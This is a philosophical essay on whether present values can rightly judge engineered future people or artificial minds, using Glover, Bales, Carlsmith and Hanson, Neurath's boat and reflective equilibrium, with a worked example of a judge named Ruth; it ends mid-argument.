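# Judging futures by the values we now hold: Neurath's boat and the standpoint reply

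## The dispute over judging engineered descendants

Anyone who compares possible long-term futures can judge which would be better only by present values. Those values came from evolution, culture and upbringing, and a different history would have produced others. This is an old worry, but genetic engineering and, more recently, the prospect of artificial minds have made it more pressing, because those who make a future may also be able to choose what its inhabitants will care about. Philosophers and some economists and AI researchers disagree about how much today's judgment counts when the inhabitants reach the opposite judgment.

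The stock example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a state breeds and conditions each caste to like its lot. Attendants show flowers to babies of the servile Delta caste and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up hating nature and waste no working time on it. Most readers condemn this society, but its inhabitants rate it highly. In *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984), the philosopher Jonathan Glover treated this conflict as a general difficulty for anyone deciding about the human future. He contrasted the reader's verdict with the view of the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that a designer should aim at a world that its own inhabitants will like, and that a critic who says he wouldn't like it is only reporting what his own conditioning taught him to enjoy.

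A standard complaint against planned utopias is that future people will not share the planner's tastes. Glover saw that a planner who can genetically engineer people could answer this by designing them to fit the plan. In 1984 Glover had to make up thought experiments about genetic choices, but Glover later remarks on the book's web page that writers on the subject can now discuss actual cases.

An *evaluator* is a person or any other mind that can rank one state of affairs above another. A *value* is something an evaluator cares about in a settled way and would want to go on caring about. Glover likes espresso and talking to friends. He would not much mind losing his taste for coffee, but he would do a lot to resist losing his pleasure in his friends' company, so only his attachment to his friends' company is a value in this sense.

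*Endorsement* is an evaluator's approval of her own life and values. Glover's more exact notion, "internal adequacy", requires that she prefer her way of life to every alternative she knows of and also find it worthwhile in itself. The second requirement excludes a grim life that she prefers only because the alternatives are worse. Endorsement in this sense depends on which alternatives she knows about, and her makers may have arranged that too.

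Everyone's values have a *contingent origin*, meaning that people would have had different values if their evolution, culture or upbringing had gone differently. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, use this point to argue that people who want to protect human nature from biotechnology need to explain why features that blind evolution happened to select should have value in themselves.

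*Engineered descendants* are future people or minds, biological or artificial, whose makers deliberately shaped their values. Counting artificial minds as descendants is contentious. The economist Robin Hanson argues for it in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" and attributes hostility towards them to an evolved fear of strangers. Hanson also expects ordinary human descendants to end up with very different values, even if nobody designs them. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed at rates roughly tracking technology and the economy, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants' values would differ greatly from ours even if we refused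 to engineer anyone, though nobody could then be held responsible for the particular values that resulted.

### The symmetry objection and the standpoint reply

Suppose a person today condemns a world of contented castes, and an inhabitant defends it. The *symmetry objection* is an argument that the critic has no better claim than the inhabitant:

1. Causes that had nothing to do with correctness gave the critic her values. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and her culture and family passed on what they happened to have.
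2. Causes that had nothing to do with correctness also gave the engineered descendants theirs. Their makers picked the values, but picked them for convenience, or by the light of makers' values that were themselves accidental.
3. When two evaluators' values share this defect, neither evaluator may treat her own as the standard for judging the other's.
4. So the critic's condemnation carries no more weight than the inhabitants' approval.

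Steps 1 and 2 are mostly historical claims. The argument depends mainly on step 3, which infers what people may do with their values from how they acquired them. Taken strictly, step 3 also puts the critic and the inhabitants on an equal footing. People who find the objection persuasive often conclude from "the critic has no better claim" that "the inhabitants' verdict should stand", but that needs an extra premise, perhaps that a life is for the person living it to assess.

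Glover raises a version of the objection against himself. He imagines a Human Zoo, a world of contented people who have all chosen their own pursuits, such as rolling stones, building towers out of marzipan or knitting huge maps of the moon. Their lives have autonomy, variety and satisfaction, so an observer who still finds them poor must be relying on some judgment about their quality. Glover asks how far that judgment is just a bias produced by our present genes and conditioning.

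A critic might distrust any mind whose values differ from hers. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith follows that policy to its end. Humans, like AIs, reflect on their values from contingent starting points, which vary from person to person. An evaluator who expects ruin from every small difference will come to distrust other people, then her own future self, until she trusts only the person she is at this moment. Even reading a book or feeling ill could change her enough to lose that trust. Carlsmith doesn't recommend this, and he questions the assumption behind it, that small differences in values become enormous once a powerful agent pursues them to the limit. Still, a critic who relies on mere difference has to say where her distrust stops.

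Defenders of the *standpoint reply* accept that accidents produced our values but deny that this alone disqualifies us from judging by them. They argue that every evaluation starts from values that some evaluator already has. A critic who set aside all her values because of their accidental origin would have no basis for ranking futures. She could not prefer the inhabitants' verdict to her own, or even object that privileging one's own values is unfair, because she would have set aside fairness too. Glover makes the central point when he writes that in deciding what to do there is "no total escape from our own viewpoint", and that anyone who gives weight to future attitudes she does not share must do so because her own values call for it. He also thinks it parochial to consult only one's own outlook, so on his version the critic remains open to correction. On this reply, the inhabitants may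 likewise judge her by their own values, but each of its premises needs a separate defence.

### Three test futures

Three imagined societies will serve as test cases. No author has proposed them, though each resembles examples in the literature.

The Merged share their memories. Each of them remembers everyone's childhood, and none of them wants privacy or solitude any more. They do nothing that most people would call wicked, but they no longer care about something that matters a good deal to people now, so the case tests how an evaluator handles values that are strange to her. The most similar case is Glover's transparent world, in which a thought-reading machine lets everyone read everyone else's mind. Glover thinks this would make deception impossible and relieve some people of the loneliness of having experiences they cannot share, but that constant exposure might push everyone towards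 conformity of thought as well as behaviour. He adds that people in the transparent world may look back on present lives with far more horror than present people feel at the thought of joining them, much as one might pity neighbours who spend their lives hiding behind fences and hedges. The Merged are stranger still, because when people share memories it is less clear where one person stops and the next begins.

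The Contented Servants obey a ruling few and find fulfilment in it because their makers designed them to. They are a test case for values that present people condemn. The case needs careful stipulation, and the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) supplies most of it in *Against Willing Servitude*. He considers AI systems that matter morally for their own sake and want only to serve humans. He assumes that they are roughly as sophisticated as humans, that service makes them happy and never involves them in wrongdoing, that they could leave whenever they liked, and that they came into existence with these desires, so nobody overwrote earlier ones. If all this is true of the Contented Servants, the usual complaints about slavery (the misery, the force, the thwarted hopes) do not apply to them.

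Bales thinks there is still an objection to creating willing servants. He argues that external causes shape everyone's desires without destroying anyone's autonomy, but that an agent who creates another being as a servant does impair that being's autonomy. His case rests on assumptions that he admits are controversial, chiefly that autonomy depends on a person's relations to others and on the history of her desires. Glover considers a utopian planner who defends the same arrangement on the grounds that the servants like it. "We make slavery acceptable by designing people who like being slaves", Glover observes, and the same method would silence any objection to anything. This is a strong reason to doubt that endorsement is enough, but not yet a reason to think the critic's own standard is correct.

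The Wider Circle give full moral concern to animals, as their makers intended, and regard the present treatment of animals as an atrocity. The case tests what a present evaluator should make of values by which her descendants condemn her. She cannot call their charge alien, because many people already feel some of its force. Her position resembles that of a slaveholding Greek judged by a modern reader. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, sets out the traditional hope that Aristotle would come to agree if someone explained to him why nobody is by nature another person's property, and that by his own lights he would therefore have been wrong to prevent abolition. Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greek might have stayed horrified after any amount of explanation. People today might likewise stay horrified by the Wider Circle,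 and it would then be harder to say what to conclude from their horror.

### Judging, being right and acting

Arguments about such futures tend to conflate three questions: whether present evaluators may judge these societies at all, whether their judgment is more likely to be right than the inhabitants', and whether the evaluators may act on that judgment to shape who the inhabitants will be.

The standpoint reply bears directly only on whether we are qualified to judge. Even if no accident of birth disqualifies us, we may be badly mistaken about the Merged, just as a qualified juror can reach the wrong verdict.

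Who is right is harder to settle than it looks, partly because endorsing one's own values is weak evidence that they are good. Carlsmith notes that basically anyone created with some set of values is glad that the process did not produce a different sort of agent. Beings whose goal was to maximise suffering would be glad too, but their gladness is no evidence about whether present people should create them. The critic is just as pleased to have her own values, so her endorsement is equally weak evidence.

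Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, reaches a related result from an ordinary case. A girl of fourteen is considering whether to have a child. She knows that if she does, she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. Harman holds that she should still wait. The later preference is reasonable because of a love that does not yet exist, so it cannot justify the choice now. Harman therefore rejects the tempting principle that people should now prefer whatever they will later reasonably prefer, provided they will be no worse placed to judge. She extends this point to grown children who are glad of the decisions that formed them. By the same reasoning, the Contented Servants could reasonably be glad to exist even if nobody should have made them. But Harman's argument relies on an independent judgment that waiting would be better, and the parties to the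 dispute over engineered descendants disagree about judgments of that kind.

Better evidence might come from people who have tried both lives. Glover proposes a "symmetry test" for bias, which is largely unrelated to the symmetry objection. A way of life has evidence in its favour if people who have experienced both prefer it, whichever of the two they are now living. Freedom from headaches easily passes this test. If each group prefers its own condition, the test favours neither. It cannot compare one person in one state with a different person in another, which genetic engineering often requires. It can also never count decisively against a world whose designers have adjusted the inhabitants' preferences in its favour, so it is least useful for the Contented Servants, where we would most want to use it. It is also disputed whether there is a fact for either side to be right about. Glover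 thinks people can disagree about the worth of a life without describing the same objective state of affairs.

How someone judges engineered descendants, and how confident she is in that judgment, may not settle how she should act. She might judge the Merged to be a loss, have little confidence in the judgment, and leave them alone. She might be sure that nobody should create the Contented Servants and yet think it wrong to re-engineer them once they exist. Bales confines his argument to their creation for this sort of reason, because how to treat existing servants is a separate matter. If she suspected that the Wider Circle are right about animals, she would have some reason to help bring them about, against her own habits.

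Influencing who comes to exist also differs from interfering with someone who already exists. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. A bystander diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. The bystander has not brainwashed Sally, because Sally never existed. Carlsmith adds that training current AI systems is unlike creating a mind from scratch and raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. Yet he says he remains uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people, even supposing that those values would otherwise horrify present people after full reflection.

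Hanson turns that discomfort into a challenge. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson asks the AI researcher Katja Grace why descendants should not choose what they become, given that earlier generations took the same risk in allowing the present one. He says it would have been a bad idea for people in 1960 to settle what all future computers could be like. Grace replies that people then did build the computers they wanted, and Hanson answers that they did not try to constrain all the later ones. Grace's own principle, which she had stated earlier, is that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. Hanson's appeal to choice fits drifting descendants better than engineered ones, because whoever designs a mind from the beginning also picks the values it will choose with, leaving no undesigned descendant to defer to.

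The legal theorist Bruce Ackerman tried to keep the designers neutral. As Glover reports the proposal, parents would have no right to mould their offspring one way rather than another, and a genetic lottery would decide instead, excluding only traits that every living person considers a disadvantage. Glover objects that a single person who believes suffering is ennobling would be enough to keep avoidable genetic disorders in the lottery.

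## Neurath's boat and reflective equilibrium: revising values from within

The standpoint reply grants that each of us judges futures by values we already hold. But if a person can check her values only by using her values, she may never discover that some of them are bad. Defenders of the reply often answer this worry with a simile from Otto Neurath (1882–1945), a social scientist and one of the leaders of the Vienna Circle. Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who rebuild their ship at sea. They never reach a harbour, so they have to stand on some planks while they replace others.

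### The ship in Neurath and Quine

Neurath used this simile for different purposes at different times, but not to write about ethics. It first appeared in a 1913 article on the economics of war, which he was then trying to establish as a separate discipline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, his study of the Balkan wars had led him to think of a war economy as one that runs on goods, not money. To establish this discipline, he had to rework the concepts of economics while still using them.

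Neurath used the ship image again in 1921, in a polemic against Oswald Spengler, the author of *The Decline of the West*. This time it illustrated how concepts depend on each other, so that a thinker can only develop new ones out of old ones. His sailors "must reconstruct their ship but are never able to start afresh from the bottom". When they take a beam away, they must put in another at once, while the rest of the ship supports them. Given enough old beams and driftwood, they can eventually give the whole ship a new shape. Neurath was aware of the contrast with René Descartes, who had compared reforming his beliefs to pulling down a house and rebuilding it from the ground.

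The best-known version of the image is in *Protocol Sentences* (Neurath, 1932), where Neurath used the ship to argue against his Vienna Circle colleague Rudolf Carnap. A protocol sentence records an observation and includes the observer's name, such as a note that at 3:15 Otto saw a table in the room. Carnap had held that such sentences need no verification, which would give science a secure starting point. Neurath replied that it has none, because the sailors have no dry dock where they could take the ship apart and rebuild it from the best materials. He was also less hopeful about the outcome than in 1921. Vague expressions always remain part of the ship, and making one part more precise may make another vaguer. Neurath called these expressions *Ballungen*, or "verbal clusters" in the translation quoted in *Otto Neurath's Isotype and his philosophy of language* (History and Philosophy of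 the Language Sciences, 2013).

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the simile famous in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine put philosophers in the boat with the scientists and denied that they can check science from outside it. He combined this with a view now called Quine/Duhem holism, after Quine and the French physicist Pierre Duhem. On this view, an experiment tests a whole group of beliefs together. If a physicist expects an electron to leave a trail in a cloud chamber and sees no trail, the electron may be missing, the chamber may be broken, or her theory of electrons may be wrong. The result shows that at least one of her beliefs is wrong, but she has to decide which.

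Müller (2020), in *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, argues that the same holds for moral beliefs. Suppose a woman believes that her gardener is morally faultless and that killing a human being is always wrong. Together these beliefs imply that the gardener has not killed the cook. If she then sees him do it, she knows that at least one of them is false, but she can't tell from what she saw whether to think less of the gardener or to allow exceptions to the rule. Müller adds that the inference can also run the other way. If the evidence against the gardener is only circumstantial, her moral confidence in him might reasonably lead her to look for a flaw in the detective's reasoning. He concedes that observation constrains ethics less than it constrains science. This matters for engineered descendants, because the Merged and a present critic might agree on every observable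 fact and still disagree about privacy.

### Three claims in the simile

The simile combines three claims, and people who appeal to it in defence of their own values sometimes want only the first.

The first claim is that there is no dry dock, meaning that nobody can suspend all her beliefs and rebuild from materials she has separately found to be sound. The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen disputed this in 1968. He argued that our ancestors must have made the first raft out of driftwood while swimming, so we too could jump into the water and retrace how they did it. Lorenzen had language and method in mind. His proposal looks much less promising for values, because a swimmer who had left all her values on board would have no reason to build a raft or to prefer one raft to another.

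In *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, Zovko and Renić (2024) argue that shipbuilders can replace a hull plank by plank only in a dock, never on the open sea. The corresponding worry about values is that some faults may affect every value a person could rely on to correct them. The philosopher Sharon Street raises a worry of this kind about evolution's influence on our moral judgments.

The second claim is that any plank may be discarded. Neurath illustrates it with an imaginary scholar, Kalon, who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he has just seen nothing in the room except a table, and with his right that he has just seen nothing except a bird. Scientists can't keep both sentences, even if nobody can tell which to reject or whether to reject both. Neurath concludes that "the fate of being discarded may befall even a protocol sentence", meaning an observer's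 report, and that scientists may likewise reject such a report when it clashes with a larger body of theory.

This claim is a reason to reject a dogmatic use of the standpoint reply. Someone who argues that nothing can count against her values because they are her starting point gives them the immunity that Carnap wanted to give protocol sentences, and Neurath argued in 1932 that no sentence has it. He also denied that a person's own reports deserve special treatment. People do cling to their own protocols more stubbornly than to other people's, but Neurath called this "a historical accident" of no real significance for science, and thought he might well have to discard one of his own sentences and adopt someone else's. He said that Robinson Crusoe stands to the Crusoe of yesterday exactly as he stands to Friday, so even Crusoe's own old notes are another person's testimony. Neurath was discussing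 reports of fact, and someone might think that values differ in this respect. But his boat only supports starting from our present values. Ranking them above other people's because they are ours requires another argument, such as the one Richard Rorty added to the boat image when he defended his ethnocentrism.

Reluctance to revise a principle need not be dogmatic. Müller points out that physicists would not give up the conservation of energy because of one apparent perpetual motion machine. They would look for a form of energy they had overlooked, and he says that deformation energy began as little more than a label for missing amounts. Similarly, a committed pacifist keeps looking for a peaceful solution after her first proposal fails. Müller requires both to be willing to drop the principle if it keeps getting in the way of fruitful responses to new experience. A critic of the Contented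 Servants might treat her opposition to servitude like this, keeping it through many ingenious counterexamples while still being able to say what would change her mind.

The third claim is that the sailors cannot replace everything at once. A person who woke up tomorrow with the values of the Merged would not have revised her present values, because nothing she now believes would have given her a reason for the change. But she might come to hold those values by small steps, each reasonable to her at the time. The 1921 version of the simile explicitly allows for a completely new ship. Neither Neurath nor Quine gives a rule for telling whether the new ship is better, so the simile leaves open how a series of sensible repairs differs from drift.

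### Reflective equilibrium step by step

In 1932 Neurath argued against *foundationalism*, the view that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs and support all the rest. Foundationalism is attractive because it ends a regress. If B supports A and C supports B, something must support C, and so on forever unless the chain reaches a belief that needs no further support. Coherentists instead end the regress by holding that beliefs support one another in a network, with no belief as the foundation. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known method for revising moral beliefs in this spirit, although philosophers disagree about whether it is purely coherentist.

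The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed reflective equilibrium in 1955, though not under that name, as a way to justify rules of logic. A good rule of inference must fit the particular inferences we accept, and we should give up an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to abandon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, mentions the gambler's fallacy as a case where practice needs correcting. A gambler may feel sure that black is due after a long run of red, but he also accepts that one spin does not affect the next. Because that rule makes sense of many other inferences he trusts, he gives up the hunch.

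John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used it to defend principles for a just society. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. The judge collects her *considered judgments*. These are the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer, and they may concern particular cases or general matters.
2. She looks for principles that account for these judgments and also give answers in cases she has not yet thought about.
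3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one of them. She may give up a judgment because the principle explains so many others, or give up the principle because she cannot accept what it implies.
4. She considers rival principles, the arguments on each side, and whatever else she believes that bears on the matter, such as theories about psychology, society or what a person is.
5. She stops when all these beliefs support each other and she has no inclination to revise any of them further. A new case or argument may start her off again.

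A judge who stops after the first three steps, having made only small changes to her starting judgments, reaches a *narrow* equilibrium. The fourth step makes it *wide*. The earlier *Reflective Equilibrium* entry gives an example of how even the narrow kind can change a judgment. Many people start out thinking that doctors should no more ration treatment by age than by race. Then they notice that everybody ages and nobody changes race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently, applied over whole lifetimes, need not leave some people worse off than others. Some of them come to accept age rationing under certain conditions.

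Wide equilibrium is more demanding. Ideally, the judge considers every principle that could plausibly fit her judgments and every argument for each, though Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes several disputes about the details, two of which affect how a judge should approach strange futures.

Rawls let the judge discard her hesitant judgments, but the philosopher Carl Knight argues against this in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. He imagines someone with ten hesitant judgments that fit one principle and one confident judgment that fits a rival. If she discards the hesitant judgments before she starts, the rival wins automatically, although the first principle agrees with far more of what she thinks. Most people's judgments about the Merged are hesitant, and if they followed Rawls they would ignore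 their own doubts in the cases where they have most reason to take them seriously.

The second dispute is about how much weight to give the starting judgments. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, since a person could otherwise make her beliefs fit together by ignoring whatever did not suit them. Michael DePaul gives them no priority, and he allows that a person may undergo something like a conversion and end up with a very different moral outlook. Knight sides with DePaul and thinks a judge should also seek out experiences that may correct her upbringing, including novels and films about lives unlike her own. On this view, a present judge could come to sympathise with the Merged through reflection without making any mistake of method.

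### A judge considers the Merged

Take a judge called Ruth, who starts with five considered judgments:

1. It is wrong to read someone's diary without her permission, even if she never finds out.
2. A couple who choose to tell each other everything do nothing wrong.
3. It is bad for a person to have nobody who understands her.
4. People should be able to entertain an unpopular idea without their neighbours knowing.
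5. A life without solitude is a bad life.

She also accepts the principle that any loss of privacy makes a society worse, and that a greater loss makes it worse than a smaller one does. This accounts well for judgments 1, 4 and 5. The candid couple in judgment 2 are a slightly awkward case for it, but Ruth regards them as a minor exception. She thinks judgment 3 has nothing to do with privacy.

Ruth then compares the Merged, who share their memories, with a police state where agents open letters and hide microphones in bedrooms. People in the police state can still keep a thought to themselves, and the Merged can't. Her principle therefore implies that the Merged have suffered the greater loss and are, in this respect, the worse society. Ruth does not believe this. Even leaving aside the fear and the prisons, she thinks the police state treats its people's privacy worse than the Merged treat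 theirs. This sixth judgment conflicts with her principle.

Like the woman with the gardener, Ruth knows she has to give something up but doesn't know what. She could keep the principle and drop judgment 6. But then she should also say that the candid couple have lost more than a couple in which one partner secretly reads a few of the other's letters. That seems wrong to her too, so she would be giving up two judgments she is sure of to save one principle.

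Ruth could also deny that the Merged lack privacy. If people who share every memory are a single person, they have no one else to hide anything from. But Ruth has no independent reason to accept this theory of what a person is, and the Merged still seem to act and talk as many people. She would be adopting it only to solve her problem. She doesn't adopt it, because that would violate the philosopher Norman Daniels's *independence constraint*, under which a background theory adds support to a moral principle only if the theory rests on something other than the judgments that already support the principle.

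So Ruth revises the principle. She decides that reading the diary was wrong because the diarist had no say in who knew their thoughts, not simply because someone else knew them. Her new principle is that people should control who knows their thoughts. This explains judgments 1 and 4, and also judgment 6, because the agents secretly take that control from their victims. The couple in judgment 2 no longer need an exception, since each chose to talk.

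Judgment 5 now has less support. Someone can have full control over who knows her thoughts and never choose to be alone, so the new principle gives no reason to think that a life without solitude is bad. Ruth could keep the judgment anyway. But she was an only child with her own bedroom, and a friend who grew up as one of nine in two rooms likes company all day and seems to live as well as anyone. Learning where a value came from does not always weaken it. In *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, James Lenman (2015) notes that he cares about children partly because he is a mammal, and that knowing this doesn't make him care less. Ruth's attachment to solitude is different because she sees nothing else wrong with her friend's life. Once she has a good explanation of why they disagree, she narrows judgment 5 to say that a lack of solitude is bad for someone who wants solitude.

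When Ruth returns to the Merged, the narrowed judgment 5 gives her no complaint about them, because none of them wants to be alone. Judgment 3 counts in their favour, since all of them have people who understand them. The new principle still gives her a complaint, though not the one she began with. The candid couple could stop telling each other things tomorrow, but no Merged person can keep a memory private. Ruth thinks the couple would lose something if they lost the power to stop, even if they never used it, so she thinks the Merged lack something too. She also recalls Glover's worry that people who can read one another's minds would drift into conformity, which would make judgment 4 relevant. She gives this worry little weight for now, because it is based on how people behave when they fear their neighbours' opinions, and the Merged may have no such fear.

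Ruth began with a principle that ranked the Merged below a police state. She now thinks that their inability to withhold anything is a fault but their openness is not, and that a version of the Merged whose members could hold back a memory would meet her objection. She kept judgments 1 to 4 because she was surer of them than of the principle. She replaced the principle because keeping it would have meant giving up two of her firmest judgments, and she narrowed judgment 5 because it had lost the principle's support.

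Neurath's remark about vagueness applies to Ruth's result. "Privacy" was one of his verbal clusters, and she has made it more precise by talking about control. But it is unclear whether a person controls who knows her thoughts if her makers designed her never to want to hide them. The vagueness is now in "control" instead of "privacy", and a defender of the Merged would challenge her on this point.

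A judge who started with the same list but loved solitude more than Ruth does might have concluded that the friend from the crowded house had missed out on something without realising it. She could then have kept judgment 5 in its original form and condemned the Merged more severely, while being just as consistent as Ruth. Chance may also play a part. The Stanford entry cites a 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in which the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' verdicts, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Ruth might have reached a different equilibrium if she had thought about her friend before the police state.

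### The objection from many coherent systems

Moritz Schlick, the philosopher around whom the Vienna Circle had formed, raised the general objection to the Circle's coherentists in 1934. If coherence is the test of truth, he argued, a fairy tale free of contradictions is as true as a chemistry textbook. Neurath was open to this objection because he had written that scientists call a new sentence "true" when they accept it and adjust their system to make room for it. New World Encyclopedia's *Otto Neurath* classes his view as a coherence theory of truth.

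Carl Hempel, a younger philosopher close to the Circle, answered that we need not choose among all the coherent systems someone could write down, because the one that counts is the one the scientists of our own culture accept. This rules out the fairy tale, which no scientist believes. But Hempel picks the system by a historical fact about which one people hold, not by its coherence. His answer also doesn't help when two communities sincerely hold different coherent systems, as would happen if the Merged existed alongside people like Ruth.

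Defenders of reflective equilibrium can avoid part of Schlick's objection, because most of them offer the method as an account of what justifies a belief, not of what makes it true. In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt made the same complaint about justification, asking, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" He argued that greater coherence makes beliefs better justified only if some of them are already credible for another reason, as reports of observation are. In his view, firm moral convictions lack this independent credibility.

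Other critics attacked the starting judgments directly. In 1974 Peter Singer traced our particular moral judgments to discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped a group to survive. In 2005 he added an evolutionary explanation of why many people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing others, but acceptable to divert the trolley by a switch so that it kills one person instead. He suggested that our ancestors had long experience of killing at close quarters and none of killing by switches, and that this difference has no moral importance. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagined someone who calmly and confidently judges, with nothing to gain from it, that killing people at random is morally required. This judgment would pass all of Rawls's filters, and a person who started from it could bring her other beliefs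 into line. Kelly and McGrath concluded that the method can't be enough by itself, because it needs some other assurance that its starting judgments are sound.

Knight replies to Brandt that a considered judgment has some initial credibility. The filters remove certain known causes of error. Reflection may bring a person closer to the truth, and no one has shown that it takes her further away. Moral truth may also depend in some way on what people believe after reflection, and any chance that it does makes a belief held on reflection slightly more likely to be true. Knight admits that this evidence is weak, but he thinks weak evidence can be enough when there is none on the other side, and Brandt has no observations that show what is right or wrong.

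Brandt overstated his case if he meant that a moral conviction counts for nothing. But Knight's reply does little to help Ruth in a dispute with the Merged, because it gives the same small amount of credibility to anyone's reflective convictions, including a Merged judge's.

A different reply relies on the process of reflection. A judge who learns of Singer's explanation can add it to her background theories and, if it persuades her, trust her reaction to the footbridge less. The method can thus take in its critics' own arguments. Singer complained that this makes it nearly vacuous, because its defenders absorb every criticism of it. T. M. Scanlon, one of those defenders, accepts much of this but says that the method still forbids certifying or excluding any class of moral judgments in advance. That is a real restriction, but it governs how Ruth should argue with the Merged and doesn't settle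 which of them is right.

Kelly and McGrath's random killer is harder to deal with. Knight compares such a person to a scientist so rigidly committed to creationism that laboratory work does not change her belief. He thinks the fault lies in what she started with. That seems right, but it concedes the critics' main point that poor starting judgments can survive the whole procedure. Knight accepts that the method can do very little about prejudices that run very deep, and he thinks no other method of justification in ethics can take a person outside her moral tradition either.

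Lenman rejects Kelly and McGrath's assumption that moral inquiry is an attempt to discover facts that hold independently of us. If it were, we would need a reason to trust our starting judgments as evidence. Lenman, following Bernard Williams, thinks that moral inquiry is closer to politics. People who have to live together are looking for rules that all of them can accept and justify to each other. When Lenman says "We start from here", he means that their starting judgments matter because they are theirs.

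Lenman sees that this may seem to reduce ethics to mob psychology, in which a group believes whatever its members happen to be shouting. He answers that there are still better and worse ways to form a moral view. People once settled disputes by combat, which was stupid because the outcome of a fight depends on nothing relevant to the dispute. A boy who bullies a classmate at thirteen and is ashamed of it at fifteen has improved because he now attends to how the other boy felt. Lenman accepts that he is already making moral claims when he says which things deserve attention, but he denies that anyone could do moral epistemology without making some. So Ruth can criticise the Merged only by moral argument, for instance about why it matters that they could keep a memory back. She has no further credential that makes her judgments better evidence than theirs.

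Lenman's political picture is also limited when applied to long-term futures. The people he describes can answer each other, and he wants the conversation to include everyone. Someone deciding now whether to create the Merged cannot consult them, and if she does create them, she will have determined much of what they say. At best she can imagine their side. Lenman thinks imagination and good literature help people understand outlooks very different from their own, but the people he has in mind are alive and can protest when someone misunderstands them.

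### Equally tidy equilibria

Suppose a Merged judge goes through the same five steps as Ruth. She is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from her answer. She believes that keeping a memory from the others is a kind of theft, that someone who dies with unshared memories has partly wasted them, and that her ancestors were lonely in a way they could hardly describe to each other. Her principle is that a society is better the more fully its members know one another. She tests it against difficult cases, including the police state, which she condemns because its agents learned everything about their victims and shared nothing of themselves. Her psychology explains why isolation harms people. Her theory of persons, which she accepts for reasons unrelated to privacy, treats the boundary between one mind and the next as a matter of degree. She ends in wide reflective equilibrium.

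Knight describes this situation abstractly by imagining two complete packages of judgments, principles and background theories. Each is consistent, they contradict each other, and nothing outside them bears on the choice. A person reflects fully and accepts the first. Coherence can't explain why she should, because the second is just as coherent. According to Knight, the first package is justified for her simply because she believes it, and someone else could have followed the same procedure and accepted the second. He concludes that the method contains a small foundationalist element, since a judge's actual convictions support her conclusions in a way that coherence does not. In ethics, these convictions play the role that scientists played for Hempel in his dispute with Schlick. They explain why Ruth may reason from what she believes rather than from a consistent set of convictions that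 nobody holds, and the Merged judge may do the same.

If coherence were the only test of values, engineered descendants might well do better than we do. Our values come from many sources and often conflict, whereas the makers of the Contented Servants could find and remove conflicts in a proposed set of values before creating anybody. A servant might wish above all to serve and believe that a good life is a life of service, and on her theory of persons some minds might flourish in this way. She would have very little to revise to reach reflective equilibrium. But her values would be coherent because her makers had designed them to be, so their coherence would be no evidence that service was good for her.

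Lenman's discussion of causes does not clearly settle what a designed servant should think when she learns where her wish to serve came from. He contrasts his fondness for children with an imagined case in which a hypnotist has made him feel disgust at sentences containing the word "often", so that he finds it morally disturbing that a friend often cycles to work. If he learned about the hypnotist, he would surely give up the judgment or stop endorsing it, whereas learning about the mammalian origins of his love for children leaves that love as it was. The difference is whether he still stands by the judgment once he knows its cause. The servant might learn everything about her makers and still stand by her wish to serve, because they designed it to survive the discovery. By Lenman's test, her wish resembles a parent's love more than a hypnotic suggestion, though many people would say the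 opposite.

None of this obliges Ruth to defer to the tidier system. Lenman denies that coherence is a master value. If nothing else mattered, he says, it could be sensible to become everything our present values most dispose us to loathe, as long as the result was more coherent, and he thinks that plainly would not be sensible. Ruth wants her values to fit together because she cares about them, so by her own standards she would gain nothing by exchanging them for values that fit together better.

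Scanlon suggests that Ruth should instead find out where her reasoning and the Merged judge's separated. When a conscientious person has reached a different equilibrium from ours, Scanlon does not think we must accept that her principles are justified, or even that she is justified in holding them. She may have started from different judgments, considered different principles, or resolved a conflict differently, and at each point we should ask whether her choice was better than ours. Ruth has already done this once with her friend from the crowded house, and she changed judgment 5 as a result. If she compares every step with the Merged judge's and still thinks that both reasoned well, Scanlon would have her accept that two conflicting views can be equally justified. He calls this pluralism and denies that it amounts to relativism, since the claim that two views are equally justified is as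 objective as the claim that one is better.

Ruth might well stop short of that. She could point out that the Merged judge has never kept a memory to herself and so cannot know what she is missing, and the Merged judge could reply that Ruth has never shared one. Knight would want each to seek the experience her upbringing denied her, but to do so each would have to become, at least for a while, the kind of person whose judgment is in dispute.

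## Do accidental origins disqualify a judge?

Ruth and the Merged judge have each reasoned carefully, but an objector can still ask why anyone should listen to either of them. Natural selection, her culture and a childhood with her own bedroom gave Ruth the convictions she began with. The Merged judge got hers from her makers. According to the symmetry objection, this shared defect means that neither may treat her own values as the standard for judging the other's. Defenders of the standpoint reply can start from the same facts about origins and argue for the opposite conclusion:

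1. Any evaluation of a future uses some evaluator's values.
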